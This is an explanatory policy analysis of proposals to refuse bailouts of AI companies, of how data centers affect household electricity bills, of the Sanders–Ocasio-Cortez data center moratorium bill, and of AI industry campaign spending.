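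In March 2008 the Federal Reserve lent $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase take over Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. Many lenders concluded that Washington would save the next one too. But on September 15 the government let Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank with more than $600 billion in assets, go bankrupt. Savers treat money market funds as being as safe as cash, but one of these funds had lent to Lehman, and the next day it could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors rushed to take their money out of similar funds. Those funds lent to ordinary companies for everyday expenses, so the panic quickly spread beyond finance.

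The government's refusal to rescue failing firms lasted about a day. On September 16 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgages. The Treasury guaranteed money market funds that week, and in early October Congress approved $700 billion for what became the bank rescue. Economists still disagree about how much of the panic came from Lehman's failure and how much from losses that banks had already made. In either case, officials who had just let Lehman fail were unwilling to accept the consequences of refusing the next rescue.

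The government recovered most of the money. The Treasury put about $245 billion into banks and got back about $275 billion. The Congressional Budget Office put the net cost of the whole program at about $31 billion, after losses on AIG and carmakers and spending on mortgage relief. These figures leave out the risk that taxpayers carried, which is a cost even when borrowers repay. The MIT economist Deborah Lucas estimated a cost of about $500 billion when she included that risk and the rescues of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. She found that lenders to the rescued institutions benefited most.

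Homeowners did much worse. Ten million Americans lost their homes and nearly nine million lost their jobs, according to *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Household wealth fell by 26%, and Black and Hispanic families lost a larger share of theirs. This is good evidence for Ocasio-Cortez's argument about priorities, although it doesn't show that homeowners would have been better off if the banks had failed too.

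There is less reason to rescue AI companies than to rescue banks. A bank in a panic may own sound loans that it cannot sell quickly enough, so an emergency loan can keep it open and be repaid with interest. Such a loan may not help a company that loses money on its normal business. If the government lent $50 billion to a company that spent it on chips and still could not make a profit, the money would be gone. AI companies also have no depositors who can all demand their money at once, so they would usually fail more slowly.

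A government could therefore keep a promise not to rescue OpenAI or a company like it. It would find it much harder to refuse help to banks and funds that had lent to the whole industry if they began to fail together. Lenders know this, so in the illustration above, a lender that half expected a rescue might charge 7% instead of 9%. The borrower would then get half the benefit of a guarantee that no one had approved.

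After 2008, Congress tried to make its refusals more believable. *'Let Them Fail'* (Manríquez, 2026) notes that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bars the Federal Reserve from using its emergency powers to save a single failing firm. But the Federal Reserve can still open lending programs to many firms at once, as it did in 2020, if its board and the Treasury secretary approve. The Treasury can also use its Exchange Stabilization Fund if the president agrees. Ocasio-Cortez told her colleagues not to entertain a bailout, but under current law they might not be asked to approve one.

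Some opponents of a bailout prefer to set conditions in advance. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, told Quartz that he would not sign off on any rescue without "vigorous oversight" already in place. Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies or the financial firms behind them, but argues that if the government gives relief, the public should get something of similar value, such as shares. Such conditions are easier to believe than a flat refusal, because officials could keep to them in a panic, but investors can also infer from them that a rescue is possible.

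### The national security case

Supporters of public help for AI often appeal to competition with China. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, did so when she raised the backstop, calling AI "almost a national strategic asset" in remarks quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Call Your Congresscritters* (2025). Supporters argue that if the armed forces and much of the economy depend on a few AI companies, the country cannot let a fall in share prices destroy them while China's government keeps funding its own.

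The danger is real, but it doesn't mean investors need protection. The country would need the data centers, the models and the people who know how to build them. The data centers and models would survive a bankruptcy, and a new owner could run them. Ramzanali wants Congress to turn data centers that lose their customers into a public cloud, meaning computing power that the government provides, and to keep funding research that companies drop. That would preserve much of what matters for security while shareholders and lenders took their losses.

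Researchers are harder to keep because they could leave for rivals, some of them abroad, while a court sorted out the debts. A delay of a few months matters in a field that moves this fast. A government worried about this could pay for specific work under contract, which Ocasio-Cortez's statement leaves open. The security argument is more convincing for such limited support than for rescuing the whole company. The argument would also be less urgent if one company failed than if a crash took down several at once.

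### House Resolution 1642

On October 29, 2026, Casar and Maxine Waters of California, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, introduced a resolution that combines refusing a bailout with a plan to help people hurt by a crash. Failed AI companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) explained the two usual routes: under Chapter 11, a company keeps operating while it renegotiates its debts, and under Chapter 7, it generally sells its assets to repay creditors. Executives who broke the law or took excessive risks would have to give back their gains, including any "survival bunkers".

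According to the Congressional Progressive Caucus's *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026), the resolution's sponsors want federal money to go to jobs, state and local services, unemployment insurance, food and housing. They also want to protect pensions and set up aid that starts automatically in a downturn. These proposals address the weakness in Ocasio-Cortez's fairness argument, which is that money saved on a bailout would not by itself reach anyone. The resolution's endorsers include the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction.

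Casar and Waters went further in their resolution than Ocasio-Cortez had at the hearing, opposing special federal help for "financial firms with exposure to the artificial intelligence sector" as well as for AI companies. Nearly every large bank has some exposure. The resolution's title refers to institutions "facing insolvency or financial collapse", but in a panic regulators often cannot tell an insolvent bank from a sound one that is short of cash. Regulators who followed the resolution strictly might refuse a loan that would have stopped the panic and been repaid in full.

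For failing financial firms, the sponsors endorse the "orderly resolution" that existing law provides. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, regulators can take over a large firm, keep its essential operations going and make its shareholders and creditors absorb the losses. They can borrow from the Treasury during the process but must recover the money from the firm's assets or from other financial firms. This would handle a failure like Lehman's better than bankruptcy alone. It could still be difficult if many firms failed in the same week, and even generous direct aid to workers would not get banks lending again.

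Pension investments also complicate refusing a bailout. According to West, New York's and Pennsylvania's state pension plans have money in a Blue Owl fund that lent money for a Meta data center in Louisiana. If the project failed and the government covered the pension plans' losses, it would be rescuing some of the investors behind the loan. Casar and Waters could reasonably call that protecting retirees. But the managers of a private credit fund with many pension plans among its investors would know that the fund had a strong claim to help.

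Ocasio-Cortez was not among the 13 members named when the resolution was introduced. Her absence is not evidence that she opposes it, since members often leave their names off measures they support and can add them later.

The resolution is nonbinding, so the Federal Reserve and the Treasury would keep their emergency powers even if the House adopted it. It expires with the current Congress in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Waters is in line to chair the Financial Services Committee. Casar wants a vote early in the new Congress. Manríquez also expects serious debate over binding limits on the emergency powers. Such limits would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

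## Who pays for data centers, and the political power of AI companies

Households could pay for an AI bust through their electricity bills even if Congress never rescues an AI company. Those bills are a large part of Ocasio-Cortez's case against data centers. In March 2026, when she and Bernie Sanders proposed a national ban on building them, she said that construction was inflating bills "in communities across the country", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office.

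### How the costs reach households

Data centers affect electricity bills through the price of power and the cost of the grid. When they use more electricity, grid operators have to run power plants that are more expensive to operate, which raises the wholesale price for every utility that buys from that market. Utilities also build substations and power lines to serve data centers. State regulators usually let a utility recover the cost, plus a return for its shareholders, from all its customers over many years.

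Suppose a utility still has to recover $750 million for a grid upgrade. A data center was going to cover 80% of it, or $600 million, but the owner goes bankrupt and the data center closes. If regulators spread the $600 million over a million households and 15 years, each household pays an extra $40 a year before interest. If the utility also earns a 7% return on the unpaid balance, the charge is about $66 a year.

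A state regulator could pass the costs of a bust on to the public in an ordinary rate case, without approval from Washington. Most households couldn't avoid paying, because they can't switch to a utility with different power lines. This would not bail out the AI company, whose shareholders and lenders would still take their losses.

Regulators could make the utility's shareholders pay some of the cost, and another company might take over the data center. But a new tenant would be harder to find in a general bust, when many other data centers would also be empty.

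### Evidence on power prices

The most detailed estimates come from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions, normally three years ahead, in which it pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. It uses a forecast of demand to decide how much of this "capacity" to buy, so data centers can raise bills before they are built. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/2025 to $269.92 a year later and $325 in the latest auction, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

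PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes much of the cost to data centers. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) put their share at $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in the latest auction, and $29.4 billion, or 46%, over the last four auctions. Utility Dive reported that in the auction before the latest one, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion the monitor attributed to data centers was for data centers that did not yet exist.

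The monitor estimated that data centers' effect on capacity costs accounted for $11.11 of the $114.50 wholesale price of a megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, or 9.7%. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $111 for this if its utility passed on the full amount. The estimate leaves out any effect on energy and transmission costs, as Utility Dive (2026) noted, so the total could be higher. The consultancy E3 was a little more cautious, attributing about half of the first big jump in the capacity price to growing demand and the rest to causes such as plant retirements and changes in market rules.

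Other research suggests the opposite. A grid has large fixed costs, and a big new customer can help pay them. If a grid costs $1 billion a year to maintain and customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours, they have to pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for maintenance. If a data center uses another 2 billion without needing much new equipment, the figure falls to 8.3 cents.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tested whether this happens in practice. They work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities. Companies may choose to build where power is cheap, so a simple comparison of states could mislead. They therefore used the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. Fiber-optic cable, which data centers need, later followed the highways, but the 1947 plan should have little other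 effect on today's power prices after accounting for population and economic activity. They estimated that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5%, and that growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered them by about 6% for the average customer.

Consistent with this, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory analysis, summarized by the American Public Power Association, found that inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell from 2019 to 2024 in the states where demand grew most. In 2025, however, national retail prices rose 2.5% faster than inflation, according to E&E News' *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*.

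These findings are compatible with the monitor's. Watten and colleagues studied a period of fairly modest construction and caution that the benefit may not extend to huge AI data centers when power plants and transformers are scarce. They also warn that the benefit reverses if the expected demand does not appear, because utilities then have to recover their fixed costs from fewer kilowatt-hours. Ocasio-Cortez's claim about bills is therefore well supported for PJM since 2025 but probably wrong for the whole country over the past decade.

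Some of the expected demand may never appear. James Burke, who runs the power company Vistra, said in November 2026 that speculation by developers had inflated the lists of projects waiting for a grid connection (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). That month, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast. They worried that households would pay billions of dollars for capacity nobody needed (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

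### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders introduced the moratorium bill in the Senate on March 25, 2026, as S. 4214, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on June 24. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban the construction and upgrading of AI data centers from the day it became law. Companies would have to stop work on unfinished projects but could keep running existing data centers.

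The ban would cover any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. It would also cover sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, enough for roughly 16,000 homes, if they have the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI hardware needs. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reports that a typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. The bill has no exemptions clause, so the ban would also apply to the military, hospitals and universities.

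The ban would last until Congress passed laws that met the bill's conditions and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before their release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public. They would also have to ensure that new data centers created union jobs and did not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies. Affected communities would be able to reject a project.

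Congress would need years to agree on all this, if it ever did. But in practice the conditions are a list of demands, with the ban as leverage, because one Congress cannot bind the next and a later one could repeal the ban without meeting any of the conditions.

The bill's condition on subsidies goes further than Ocasio-Cortez did in November 2025, when she rejected a bailout but took no position on the tax credit that OpenAI wanted. Under the bill, data centers built after the moratorium could not receive that kind of credit, and probably could not receive federal loan guarantees, although the bill does not define a subsidy. The energy secretary would also have to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, including "all financial vehicles involved", which would make it easier to see who had lent money to the industry.

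The bill's opening findings quote AI leaders and scientists on job losses and catastrophe, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They do not mention household bills or a bubble. The warnings they quote are hard to reconcile with Ocasio-Cortez's later view that such fears are a distraction. The sponsors' summaries of the bill already differed slightly. Sanders's office wrote of protecting "the future of humanity", while Ocasio-Cortez's wrote of "long-term economic and social stability". The bill itself uses Sanders's phrase.

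By the end of August the House bill had 15 sponsors, including Ocasio-Cortez and Maxine Waters, and was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Both versions expire in January 2027 unless Congress acts on them first, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

They would start with more support. In June, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). On November 17, after Democrats won both chambers, a group of House members and members-elect urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). One of them was Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the top Democrat on the Rules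 Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor. Still, Daly reported in March that most lawmakers of both parties had rejected a moratorium, and President Trump, who wants more data centers, could veto one.

### Local harms, jobs and China

At an Energy and Commerce Committee session on July 21, Ocasio-Cortez answered the argument that places that refuse data centers should not have access to computing power. New York State had recently adopted its own moratorium on them. According to Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026), she said the same could be said of Silicon Valley billionaires, who put data centers in poor, rural communities instead of their own. She asked any member who wanted to live next to a data center to raise a hand.

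Ocasio-Cortez had visited Memphis the previous Friday and seen methane turbines and a water treatment plant belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. "Everyone in that area is getting poisoned," she said. She gave no measurements and mentioned coal ash on the same block, so it would be hard to tell how much of any illness the data center caused. Her complaint that local officials approve projects without telling residents is easier to check, and the bill's community veto would address it.

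Supporters of data centers say that they bring jobs and tax revenue. Trump said that only communities intent on being "backwards and poor" would resist them. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Ocasio-Cortez suggested putting one at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate. The joke fits public opinion, since 71% of Americans oppose building data centers in their area, but it doesn't answer the economic argument. Finished data centers need few staff, but building them employs many electricians and builders. In July, Ocasio-Cortez said that AI's productivity gains mean millions of people could lose their jobs. If so, a moratorium could be worth the jobs it eliminates, though the people who lost those jobs would not be the same people AI would put out of work.

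A sudden national ban would also cause some of the harm she wants to prevent. Much of the damage in a crash would come from a halt in construction, which a ban would also bring about, and companies with half-built data centers might default on their loans. Utilities that had already built equipment for those projects would try to recover the cost from other customers, as in the illustration above, and the bill has no provision for this. Companies that already had plenty of computing power would face less competition from newcomers, so the industry could become more concentrated.

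Her colleagues' most common objection is that a moratorium would help China. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, called a moratorium "China First", and Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called it "idiocy" that would let China move quicker, Latin Times (2026) reported. The sponsors' answer is a provision in the bill that would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Since the United States has no such laws itself, this would initially cut off almost every country, including its allies. The ban is a reasonable answer to the worry that companies would build abroad, but it is less convincing on China, which makes its own AI chips and could keep building with them.

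As a milder remedy for high bills, regulators can put data centers in a separate customer class with its own rates, as Latitude Media explained, and require them to pay for the equipment that serves them. In the illustration, households would owe nothing if the utility had made the data center post $600 million of collateral. A promise to pay would be worth much less, because if the company went bankrupt, the utility would have to seek repayment alongside its other creditors.

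Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and others promised at the White House in March 2026 to supply their own power and pay for upgrades. But Joseph Bowring, the PJM market monitor, told Utility Dive that the companies could not keep that promise under PJM's current rules. He wants data centers to bring their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts.

Ocasio-Cortez sounded open to something similar when she announced the bill. According to Fox News (2026), she said development could continue once companies were providing their own energy and "refusing to free ride off of the American people". Bowring's proposal would do much to meet those conditions. The bill has far broader aims, because she and Sanders also want to deal with pollution, job losses and unsafe AI products, which special rates would not fix.

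### State AI laws and "AI money"

Ocasio-Cortez also argues that AI companies use their money to escape regulation. In May 2025, House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. She said in committee that states were passing protections "that Congress refuses to take up" (WAMC, 2025). The House passed the ban as part of a tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to put a ban in the annual defense bill also failed.

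In December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge them in court (FGS Global, 2025) and threatened states with the loss of federal funding, according to *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025), from Lofgren's office. At a hearing on December 17, Ocasio-Cortez spoke about what her office's *Press Releases* call a "pattern of corruption" behind both the Republican measure and the order.

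On March 26, 2026, the day after she and Sanders announced the moratorium bill, Ocasio-Cortez wrote on X that politicians, especially Democrats, "should pledge not to take AI money". She said AI companies were "buying up influence ahead of the midterms" and that Democrats who took their money would lose authority and trust "as the public bears the cost".

AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is a large sum by the standards of elections. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates, and dark money groups do not disclose their donors. Lobbying is a separate cost. In 2024 Meta alone reported about $24 million of federal lobbying, on all subjects, while OpenAI reported less than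 $2 million. All of this is cheap for the industry, whose four biggest spenders put $180 million into AI about every four hours in 2025.

Two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, account for most of the industry's campaigning. They spent $50.7 million on the primaries, as Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* for The Intercept. Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and who lost his race for Congress. Leading the Future, whose main donors include an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

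But some of the money comes from supporters of regulation. Anthropic has helped to fund Public First, which supports AI safeguards. Ocasio-Cortez's pledge treats both sides the same, which is consistent if she objects to the influence of wealthy companies whatever their position. The pledge would also leave most of the money unaffected. A candidate can refuse a donation but cannot stop a super PAC from spending millions of dollars for or against them, so Bores could have taken the pledge and still been a target.

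Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November. Ocasio-Cortez had predicted that the money would prove "toxic", though it was a bad year for Republicans in general. The spending may still help donors if other lawmakers see what happened to Bores and decide not to regulate AI.

"Corruption" is a strong word for what the public record shows. The companies and investors spent heavily, mostly within the law, and the president gave many of them a policy they wanted. Nobody has shown that he or any member of Congress acted in exchange for money. The industry also lost a vote in Congress by 99 to 1, which shows that it does not control Congress. Her claim that AI companies are trying to buy influence is well supported, but it is less clear how much influence they have gained.

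The case for a single national rule does not depend on who pays for it. In 2025, 38 states enacted at least one AI law, according to WCBM's *White House continues its push to advance AI action plan*. A company with ten employees may need much the same legal advice about those laws as one with 10,000, so differing state rules can protect the largest companies from small competitors. Someone worried about market concentration, as Ocasio-Cortez is, has reason to take that seriously. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, defended the ten-year ban by saying "we need to have a national standard", and his party argued that Congress needed time to write one.

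That argument is much stronger for replacing state laws than for suspending them. The 2025 measure would have blocked state rules for a decade even if Congress passed none of its own. Ocasio-Cortez supports national rules, and her moratorium bill calls for federal approval of every AI product, which is stricter than anything the industry has proposed. She objects to removing the states' protections before Congress has replaced them.
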